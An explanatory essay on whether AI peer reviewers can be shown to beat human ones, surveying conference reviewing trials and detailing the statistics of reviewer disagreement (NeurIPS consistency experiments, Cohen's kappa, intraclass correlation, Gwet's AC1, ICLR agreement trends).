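# Reviewer disagreement and the problem of proving that AI reviewers are better than human ones

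## What would it mean for an AI reviewer to be better than a human one?

Peer review is the system in which researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. An AI reviewer is an AI system that reads a paper and produces criticisms, scores or a recommendation, as a human reviewer would. Researchers disagree sharply about how good these reviews are. In October 2026, King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Nine days later, Li (2026), a computational biologist, wrote in *Is AI review better than human review?* that the AI reviews he had seen were clearly worse than human ones. Both may be right about the reviews they examined. "Better" can mean several things, and all of them are hard to measure because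 experts who review the same paper often disagree.

### What a review contains, and who decides

Much of the evidence comes from computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers. The review form of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is fairly typical. NeurIPS (2026) asks each reviewer for a short summary of the paper, an account of its strengths and weaknesses, and a few questions for the authors. Most of a review's substance is in its criticisms. A criticism is one specific point against one aspect of the paper, for instance that a proof skips a case or that an experiment lacks an obvious comparison. A review usually contains several.

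The reviewer then rates quality (roughly, whether the work is technically sound), clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. The overall score is also a recommendation, with 3 meaning "borderline reject", 4 meaning "borderline accept", and no neutral score between them. A separate confidence score runs from 1 for an educated guess to 5 for a reviewer who knows the related work and has checked the mathematics. Because the overall score combines soundness with impact, two reviewers can agree about a paper's soundness and still score it differently. A 5, for example, requires a technically solid paper that also has high impact on at least one area of AI or moderate impact on several.

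Reviewers advise the people who decide whether to accept a paper. At NeurIPS, an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a first meta-review telling the authors what might change the outcome. The authors respond, the reviewers and the area chair discuss the response, and reviewers can revise their reviews. The area chair then writes a final meta-review with a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair, who tries to keep standards consistent across area chairs. The program chairs, who run the conference, settle the complex cases. NeurIPS tells area chairs to look at the comments and not to focus too much on the scores. An area chair can overrule unanimous reviewers, but this is rare and calls for a justification as thorough as a full review.

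*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs handled 24,661 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and accepted 26.6% of them. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) Three years earlier, ICML had received 6,538 submissions.

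### AI reviewing is already common

The largest official trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of another big AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft before producing the final review. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. AAAI is continuing the pilot on similar terms for its 2027 conference, with only people making the decisions.

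Unofficial use is harder to count. The best-known figure comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, in which Emi (2025) ran a detector on reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, so its error rates matter. As a check, Emi also ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of the fully human ones as fully AI-generated. But detectors often classify reviews that a person wrote and an AI then polished as AI-written, according to a test of five detectors that Kim and colleagues cite, so the 21% may be somewhat too high. ICLR permitted AI use, provided that reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

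Bans do not seem to stop reviewers from using language models. ICML 2026 prohibited some reviewers from using them at all, but Kim and colleagues, using Pangram's detector, estimated that only 52.2% of the reviews under this policy were human-written. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a model. Either the detector overcounts or reviewers underreport, and probably both. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers across scholarly publishing use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers.

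Authors use AI reviewers too, before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that offers ICLR 2027 authors free AI feedback on their drafts, after similar programs at three other conferences. Only the authors see this feedback, not the conference's reviewers or chairs. A tool can be very good at giving authors feedback without being fit to help decide which papers a conference accepts.

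### Better verdicts, better criticisms or better outcomes

"Better" could mean that the AI's verdicts are more accurate, with scores or accept and reject recommendations closer to what the papers deserve. To show this, an evaluator would need to compare AI and human verdicts on papers whose merit had been established without relying on the reviewers being tested. The AAAI-26 system can't be tested this way because it gave no verdicts.

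A different claim is that the AI's criticisms are more correct and more useful. Testing this requires people (or some other trustworthy check) to go through the criticisms one at a time and judge whether each is true of the paper, whether it matters, and whether the authors could act on it. They also need to check whether the review missed a more serious problem. A review can be accurate without being very useful. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou said AI is good at finding checkable inconsistencies, such as a number in a table that does not match the text, but weak at judging novelty and significance. Such a reviewer could make more true criticisms than any human and still miss the flaw that should get the paper rejected. Most of the favourable evidence so far concerns the quality of reviews. King and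 Worthington had an AI judge choose between an AI review and a human one, and former journal editors did the same for a sample of the papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals.

The most ambitious claim is that using AI reviewers leads to better papers and better decisions. Good reviews don't guarantee either. At AAAI-26, only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The natural test is to randomly assign AI reviews to some papers and not others, then measure the quality of the revised papers and the decisions. King and Worthington say that they did not measure whether revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if everyone switched to AI reviewing. Li says that no study has tested AI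 reviews in a realistic version of the standard cycle, where authors must answer every point. He has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Even if all of them were correct, the weeks spent answering them might have been better spent on other work.

ICML 2026 randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers either to the ban on language models or to a permissive policy, which allowed their use for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions, with the conference accepting 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other. This is only partial evidence about AI reviewers, because the permissive policy did not allow them and many people broke the rules under both policies. Two policies can also accept the same share of papers while picking quite different ones, and an acceptance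 rate doesn't measure which picks were better.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that 31% of the ICML authors who responded to a survey ran entirely new experiments because of the tool's feedback. This is a substantial effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show that the papers improved, because a new experiment may not make a paper better. These authors also chose to use the tool and to answer the survey, and there was no comparison group.

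NeurIPS has designed a cleaner experiment for 2026. It randomly assigns each consenting reviewer, separately for each paper, to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that gives more structured guidance. Area chairs who do not know the assignment then assess the reviews. The results should give some evidence on whether AI help produces better criticisms. They will not show how well an AI reviewer does on its own, or whether the conference accepted better papers.

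### Agreement, reliability and validity

All of these tests would be easy with an answer key, a record of the correct judgments that evaluators could use to mark a reviewer. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "ground truth". Without it, evaluators tend to measure agreement, which is not the same as correctness.

Test theory provides the standard terms, reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the papers rather than the reviewers. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, such as a paper's soundness or importance. Raters can agree and still be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would not have noticed this failure, because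 the other 78 reviews agreed in missing the flaw.

AI reviewers can have the same problem. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that the scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only at 0.15 with human scores. They also had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. If several AI reviewers give higher scores to a certain style of prose, that shared error makes them agree more with each other.

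The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of papers on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can look impressive for bad reasons. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 papers (the numbers are invented):

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| A rejects | 13 | 62 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 62 = 74 papers, so percent agreement is 74%. But both reject most papers, and two people who reject most papers will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts that luck:

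κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer kept their own acceptance rate but decided at random. In the example, both would accept with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and both would reject with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so C = 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. Then κ = (0.74 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.31. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, so these two reviewers are less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. B accepts only 12 of the 25 papers that A accepts, which is about the same overlap as between whole committees in the NeurIPS consistency experiments.

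A program that rejects every paper unread would agree with A on 75 papers out of 100, one more than B did. Chance agreement would also be 75%, so its kappa would be 0. Anyone who reports that an AI reviewer matches human verdicts 75% of the time needs to say how many papers the humans rejected. Kappa also depends on the acceptance rate. If A and B each accepted half the papers, the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48, so kappas from conferences with different acceptance rates are not directly comparable.

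In its basic form kappa also counts every mismatch equally, so that a 3 against a 4 is as bad as a 1 against a 6. For numerical scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation. Think of each score as the overall average, plus a part that belongs to the paper and that all its reviewers share, plus a remainder that belongs to the particular reviewer on that occasion (harshness, taste, tiredness, mistakes). The intraclass correlation is the variance of the paper's part divided by the total variance:

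ICC = V(paper) / (V(paper) + V(remainder))

The ICC is the reliability of a single score. It is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper if they judge independently, because their scores then share only the paper's part. If the paper's part has a variance of 0.4 and the remainder has a variance of 0.8, the ICC is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. Averaging three reviewers' scores divides the remainder's variance by three, which raises the reliability of the average to 0.6.

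Averaging doesn't remove errors that the reviewers share, though. If all of them overrate papers with famous datasets, the formula attributes that bias to the papers themselves and counts it as reliability. The average score from thirty such reviewers would be very reliable but still too high for those papers.

Most judgments in a review can't be checked against a known correct answer. An evaluator can check a calculation, but can't look up whether an idea was important enough to publish or whether a missing experiment undermined the conclusion. So people who test AI reviewers mostly rely on human judgment, such as human scores, committee decisions, and experts' opinions of the reviews. But humans also disagree with each other, so when an AI reviewer disagrees with one of them, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the AI was wrong, the human was wrong, or the two were weighing different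 merits of the paper.

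## How often would different reviewers reach a different verdict?

The direct way to measure how much reviewers disagree is to have two groups review the same papers independently and compare their verdicts. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, in what researchers call consistency experiments, by giving a random sample of its submissions to two separate committees of reviewers and area chairs. Most other evidence comes from ordinary reviewing records, where two or three people scored the same paper.

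### The two NeurIPS experiments

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two committees. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that both groups covered the same range of expertise. Each paper's authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. The reviewers did not know which papers had a duplicate, but the area chairs did, and some may have treated those papers a little more kindly.

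Four papers dropped out. Of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, or 25.9%. This was about what people had expected. Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median answer in an online forecasting poll was around 30%. But people were shocked that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had used the other committee. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and only 22 papers were on both lists.

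That "half" was a rough figure, because it was based on fewer than 50 accepted papers per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted.

By 2021 NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment to check, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They again picked 10% of the papers at random. This time they made a hidden copy of each one, with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and did not tell any of these people about the experiment. The authors had to know, since they received two sets of reviews to answer, but the program chairs asked them to keep it confidential. When the first reviews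 came out, 882 duplicated papers were still in the running:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A does not | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

Each paper had its own pair of committees, labelled A and B here. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committee B rejected 107 of the 206 papers that committee A accepted, and committee A rejected 96 of the 195 that committee B accepted. For 50.6% of all acceptances, then, the other committee rejected the paper. The larger sample also makes this figure more reliable. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 43% to 55% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept.

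Rejections were much more stable. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 17.5% in 2014. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because both committees reject most papers.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as spotlights or, more rarely, as oral presentations. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, a blog post announcing the results, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues pointed out that the other committee rejected more than half of the spotlights (13 of 25 in one set and 13 of 23 in the other). The six papers chosen for orals were all accepted by the other committee, but only as posters.

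For 24 papers, one committee unanimously favored acceptance and the other unanimously favored rejection. The committees also disagreed about which papers raised ethical concerns. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common.

### How much better than chance?

The organisers compared their result with two committees that accept papers at random at the same average rate, 22.7%. Such committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, which the organisers describe as a 35% improvement over chance.

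Cohen's kappa gives the same answer. With P for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance, as before:

P = (99 + 580) / 882 ≈ 0.770

C = (206/882)(195/882) + (676/882)(687/882) ≈ 0.649

κ = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.345

This is close to 35% because the organisers calculated kappa in another form, 1 − (1 − P)/(1 − C), which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The 2014 table gives a kappa of 0.33. So there is no sign that decisions became less consistent as the conference grew more than fivefold, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

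The famous "half" is specific to a conference that accepts about a quarter of its papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened if NeurIPS had been more or less selective, using the area chairs' own notes on which decisions could go up or down a level:

| What the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
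|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All but the borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The actual recommendations | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

A stricter conference would be more arbitrary, even after allowing for chance. The committees were fairly good at separating the weaker papers from the rest, but they barely agreed on which papers were the best 3%. Accepting more papers would have increased agreement only slightly more than chance alone would.

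Several details could move the headline figure a few points either way. Many of the disagreements were over papers that an area chair had marked as close calls. The disagreement rate drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if a borderline acceptance paired with a rejection counts as agreement, as does a borderline rejection paired with an ordinary poster acceptance. This seems generous, because a borderline paper is still either accepted or rejected.

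Withdrawals have the opposite effect. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. The organisers counted these as agreed rejections, which is reasonable, since authors mostly withdraw when the reviews are bad, but the committees never decided on them. Excluding them, Huang gets 203 disagreements on 764 papers, or 26.6%, which lowers kappa to about 0.31. If both committees had judged all 882 papers, the disagreement rate would probably have been between 23.0% and 26.6%.

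Some authors also put more work into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper. For 50 papers, they commented only on the higher-scoring copy. This could have made the two committees more likely to disagree, but NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so the most blatant cases can't explain much of the disagreement. Less extreme favouritism may have mattered more. The duplicated papers had a somewhat lower acceptance rate per committee than the rest of the conference (22.7% compared with 25.8%), which suggests that something about the experiment changed people's behaviour.

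### Single reviewers at journals and funding agencies

A NeurIPS decision pools the opinions of several reviewers and an area chair, so single reviewers agree less than committees do. In 2021 the two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.586 by the end of the process. Huang estimates from this that the reliability of a single reviewer's score is about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three.

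These numbers are typical of other fields. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts in medicine, the natural and social sciences, economics and law. The mean reliability of a single reviewer's rating was 0.34 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.40). For the studies that reported kappa instead, the mean was 0.17. This is about half the NeurIPS kappa, but it measures agreement between individual reviewers, so it does not show that journals review worse than NeurIPS does.

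The true average may be lower than 0.34. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported less agreement. The expected reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.34 as the number of manuscripts rises from 100 to 500. Studies that did not describe their rating scale reported more agreement than those that did. The most likely explanation is publication bias, where small studies that find low agreement go unpublished. A simpler calculation, which gives large studies more weight and assumes that all the studies estimate the same underlying reliability, yields 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues found no clear difference between disciplines, or between journals that hide the authors' names from reviewers and journals that don't.

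Publication bias is less of a worry with a single large set of records. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 grant proposals to the Austrian Science Fund between 1999 and 2009. Reviewers rated each proposal from 0 to 100, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.26. Reviewers of humanities proposals agreed more than those in most other areas. The amount of money requested made almost no difference to agreement.

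Funders rely on the average of several ratings, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of such an average. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.259 and the fund's average of 2.82 reviewers per proposal, R is about 0.50. The fund would need 12 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.8, and even then a fifth of the variation would come from who happened to review the proposal. Asking for an extra review or two therefore doesn't solve the problem.

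Other studies that repeated whole decisions found similar disagreement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) collects several of them. When researchers sent 248 proposals to two agencies, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.592, almost the same as the NeurIPS figure. When two panels judged the same 65 medical proposals, their kappa was 0.23. In a 1982 study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles, and reviewers rejected eight of the nine they received.

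### Is kappa too harsh?

Baethge, Franklin and Mertens (2013) dispute that agreement is low. Their paper, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, covers 554 reviews of 206 manuscripts at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, the journal of the German Medical Association. They counted "accept" and "accept after revision" as one verdict because the editors never published a manuscript without revision. They then compared every pair of reviewers who had read the same manuscript. The pairs agreed 74.3% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.16.

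The 2014 NeurIPS committees agreed on practically the same share of papers, 74.1%, but their kappa was 0.33. The kappas differ because of how lopsided the verdicts were. Reviewers at the German journal favoured acceptance in 81% of reviews, so kappa puts their chance agreement at about 70%. Baethge and colleagues think this is unfair because reviewers don't decide at random. The editors had already weeded out the hopeless manuscripts, so when two reviewers both concluded that a manuscript was worth revising, their agreement may have been well founded. For an editor who needs to know whether to invite a revision, agreement on three manuscripts out of four may be good enough.

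They prefer a statistic by Kilem Gwet, known as AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of luck:

AC1 = (P − E) / (1 − E), where E = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the average share of "accept" verdicts. E never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided, whereas kappa's chance term grows. At the German journal q is 0.81 and E is 0.30, which gives an AC1 of 0.63, or "substantial" agreement by the usual rule of thumb. The 2021 NeurIPS table gives an AC1 of about 0.65, nearly double its kappa. The choice between kappa and AC1 matters less when verdicts are more evenly split. At one neurology journal whose data Baethge and colleagues reanalysed, reviewers agreed on 57% of manuscripts, with a kappa of 0.10 and an AC1 of 0.18.

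Baethge and colleagues are right that a low kappa can go with a high rate of agreement, and that an editor may care more about the latter. But AC1 has a serious problem, which is that it can be fairly high even when reviewers never read the manuscripts. If two reviewers each recommended acceptance for a random 81% of submissions, they would agree on about 70%, and their AC1 would be 0.56. The real reviewers' AC1 was 0.63, so by this measure most of their "substantial" agreement would have been there without any reading. Two NeurIPS committees that chose papers at random would get an AC1 of 0.46.

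AC1 may be a fair summary of how often reviewers agree, but it's a poor measure of whether they can tell one paper from another, which is what matters when testing whether an AI reviewer has learned to judge papers.

Baethge and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement on acceptances and rejections separately, which seems to be good advice whatever one thinks of AC1. When one reviewer at their journal favoured acceptance, a second reviewer agreed 84% of the time. For rejection the figure was 31%. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have given 81% and 19%. The same calculation for NeurIPS in 2021 gives 49% for acceptances and 85% for rejections, compared with 23% and 77% by chance. In both places reviewers mostly agree on the common verdict, as they would by chance, but often disagree about which papers deserve the rare one.

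### Has agreement at ICLR fallen?

The NeurIPS experiments are several years old, and submissions have kept growing. ICLR has never run a two-committee experiment, but it publishes its reviewers' scores, so outsiders can estimate what a second committee would have decided. Two papers from late 2026 made such estimates and seem to disagree. Huang found no robust trend between 2017 and 2025, while Arbuzov and colleagues concluded that agreement has fallen every year from 2023 to 2027.

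Both methods treat a rating as a noisy reading of the paper's underlying quality, converted to whatever scale ICLR used that year. "Quality" here means whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common. The model then estimates how strongly two readings of the same paper correlate before they are converted to that scale. The main difference is that Huang used the final ratings, from after the authors' rebuttal and the reviewers' discussion, while Arbuzov and colleagues used the first-round ratings, from before most of that had happened.

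| ICLR year | Reviewed papers | Correlation, first-round ratings (Arbuzov and colleagues) | Correlation, final ratings (Huang) | Accepted papers that a simulated rerun accepts again (Arbuzov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 56% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 54% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 54% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | – | 52% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | – | 47% |

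The results from Huang and from Arbuzov and colleagues are consistent for the years both cover. When Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their model to final ratings, they got almost the same values as Huang and also found no trend. Agreement has fallen in the first round, but the later stages have masked the decline.

Final ratings probably overstate how much a new committee would agree with the original one. Reviewers of the same paper see one another's scores and often move their own closer together, so a model fitted to the final ratings will overestimate how much reviewers independently agree about a paper's quality. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees discussed the same papers separately, and the correlation between their average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Huang's own test also suggests that the model overstates agreement. With four reviewers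 per paper, the model predicts that two committees will disagree on 21.9% of papers, but the NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6% of those they decided. But Huang shows that the gap could instead come from randomness in area chairs' decisions, which the main model ignores. Including it could raise the prediction to 25.7%.

The first-round decline is not a story about reviewers becoming more careless. From 2023 to 2025, when ICLR kept the same rating scale, the variance among the ratings of a single paper actually fell a little, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. The formula for the intraclass correlation shows the effect:

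2023: 0.73 / (0.73 + 2.27) ≈ 0.24

2025: 0.49 / (0.49 + 2.05) ≈ 0.19

These values are slightly below those in the table because they use the recorded ratings, which are coarser than the model's underlying readings. Reviewers disagreed about as much as before, but the papers' scores had moved closer together. Clear-accept ratings of 8 fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings, and by 2025 about six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. We can't tell from the scores whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

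Withdrawals complicate both trends. By 2025 about a quarter of ICLR's reviewed papers ended up withdrawn, most of them low scorers that any committee would have rejected. Excluding them removes easy agreements, so a rising withdrawal rate can make decisions look less consistent even if reviewing hasn't changed. Huang includes withdrawn papers when estimating reliability but leaves them out when simulating decisions. Without them, simulated disagreement with two reviewers per paper rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. Putting them back cuts this to 0.21 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Arbuzov and colleagues include withdrawn papers that had ratings wherever they could, though their main source for 2027 omits them. Adding those papers from a second archive made little difference.

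The two papers also simulate different conferences. Huang tries to imitate ICLR's full process, using a decision rule fitted to its real decisions and each year's usual number of reviewers. Huang estimates that a new committee would change the verdict on 20% to 25% of papers. This rate rises by 0.25 points a year, well within the margin of error, partly because ICLR moved from three reviews per paper to four in 2021. However, the test for a trend is weak because it has only nine yearly data points, and Huang calculates that it could reliably detect only a trend of at least 0.6 or 0.7 points a year. Huang also acknowledges making several important choices after seeing the data. The finding of "no robust trend" therefore doesn't rule out a modest one.

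Arbuzov and colleagues simulate a simpler conference that accepts the top 32% of papers on their first-round averages, with no rebuttal, discussion or area chairs. The drop in repeated acceptances from 56% to 47% (in kappa, from about 0.36 to 0.22) comes from this simulation, and nobody has observed it at ICLR. More than half of the drop came in the last year, and most of that was due to changes in the set-up rather than in the reliability of each review. For 2027, ICLR cut its rating scale to four levels, and papers had about three reviews each at the time of the snapshot, down from nearly four. With so few possible averages, 21% of the simulated papers tie at the cutoff, and the simulation picks among them at random. Real area chairs can read the reviews, so ICLR's actual list of accepted papers may be less arbitrary.

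The fall in the first-round correlation from 0.27 to 0.19 is better supported, since it comes from the ratings themselves and is well outside the margin of error. The timing leaves some doubt, because the 2027 ratings date from 6 November, when discussion had already begun, and in 2023 the estimates changed noticeably within two weeks of the reviews' release.

The first round is the more relevant benchmark for testing AI reviewers. An AI that reads a paper once and scores it is doing what a human reviewer does before seeing anyone else's opinion. At ICLR, two human reviewers' scores at that stage now correlate at about 0.2.

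## Are disagreeing reviewers making errors, or seeing different things?

Two reviewers can give the same paper different scores for at least three reasons. One may have made a random error, such as misreading a table, and might have scored the paper differently a week later. They may have different standards, for example if one is harsher or cares more about novelty, in which case each would give the same score again. Or they may have noticed different problems, for example if one checked the proof and the other knew of an earlier paper with the same result.

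Random error averages out, since some reviewers err upwards and others downwards. Differences in standards need not. Suppose reviewer A gives soundness a weight of 70% and significance 30%, while reviewer B does the reverse. They agree completely about how sound and how significant two papers are (the numbers are invented):

| | Soundness | Significance | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
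| Paper X | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Paper Y | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Reviewer A prefers paper X and reviewer B prefers paper Y, though neither has made a mistake. With equal numbers of both types of reviewer, Y has the higher average score, 7.0 to 6.5. If three-quarters of the reviewers are like A, X has the higher average, 7.0 to 6.6. Adding reviewers makes the average more stable, but which paper scores higher still depends on the mix of reviewers the conference recruits.

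Averaging helps even less when reviewers notice different problems. If one reviewer in ten finds that the main proof is wrong and the other nine like the paper, the average score will be high no matter how many reviewers there are, so the area chair would do better to check the proof.

So there may be no single correct quality score for an AI reviewer to give until somebody decides how to weigh soundness against significance. Some narrower questions about a paper, such as whether a proof is valid, do have a correct answer.

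### How much of a score do reviewers share?

Cortes and Lawrence estimated this from about 6,000 reviewer scores at NeurIPS 2014. Their model splits each score into three parts:

score = paper's part + reviewer's offset + remainder

Each score has three parts: one shared by all reviewers of the paper, an offset for how generous the reviewer is across all papers, and a remainder for what that reviewer alone thought of the paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so general harshness or generosity explains only about 9% of the variation. With the offset removed, the remainder makes up 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, which is why Cortes and Lawrence concluded that half of the variation was subjective.

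The remainder, labeled "subjective," includes random error as well as considered opinion. To separate the two, a conference would need to have the same reviewer score the same paper twice without remembering the first time, which neither NeurIPS experiment did. The share that reflects real differences of opinion could be well under half.

On the other hand, the part of a reviewer's score that other reviewers don't share may be more than half. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, the scores of two single reviewers correlate at 0.50, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence compare with the 0.50 for single reviewers. Working backwards from 0.55 gives about 0.29 for single reviewers, in line with the estimates for NeurIPS 2021. The correlation may be lower than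 the model predicts because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another.

Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers disagree partly because they weight the criteria differently, as A and B do above. They suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and letting the committee decide how to combine the scores. There is some evidence that reviewers agree less about importance than about overall quality. Reviewers in 2014 also said whether each paper could have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27. However, reviewers had only two options, which tends to lower correlations.

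### What area chairs and co-authors thought

After the 2021 experiment, the program chairs let area chairs and senior area chairs read the other committee's reviews and discussion of the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. Beygelzimer and colleagues received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

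The chairs' comments describe all three sources of disagreement to some extent. Sometimes one committee was just more generous about a borderline paper. Sometimes expert reviewers disagreed about the value of a contribution or the severity of its limitations. And sometimes one committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

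Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how common each of these was, but errors that were clearly fatal seem to have been rare. When only one committee wanted a paper, NeurIPS accepted it unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result with no easy fix. It rejected four papers for this reason. In two more cases, the committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal.

Chairs conceded the point in only 7% of responses, which may mean that plain mistakes didn't cause most of the splits. But people are reluctant to change their minds, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the chairs who replied may have been more diligent than those who didn't. Both committees gave feedback on just 18 papers, too few to tell how often both sides stood by their decisions.

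For the other 48%, the chairs seem to have thought that either verdict was defensible. Researchers who study AI judges call this rating indeterminacy, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can mislead an evaluator. If 100 reviewers split 50–50 on a paper, it may be that 50 are sure it should be accepted and 50 are sure it should be rejected. It may also be that 20 are sure it should be accepted, 20 are sure it should be rejected, and the other 60 think both verdicts are reasonable but pick one because the form requires it. The recorded votes are the same in both cases. The design of NeurIPS's current form creates this problem because it has no neutral score.

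Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their test on ratings of toxic language, the AI judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one reasonable answer. So forcing raters to pick a single answer can change which AI judge appears best, as well as make the human ratings look noisier.

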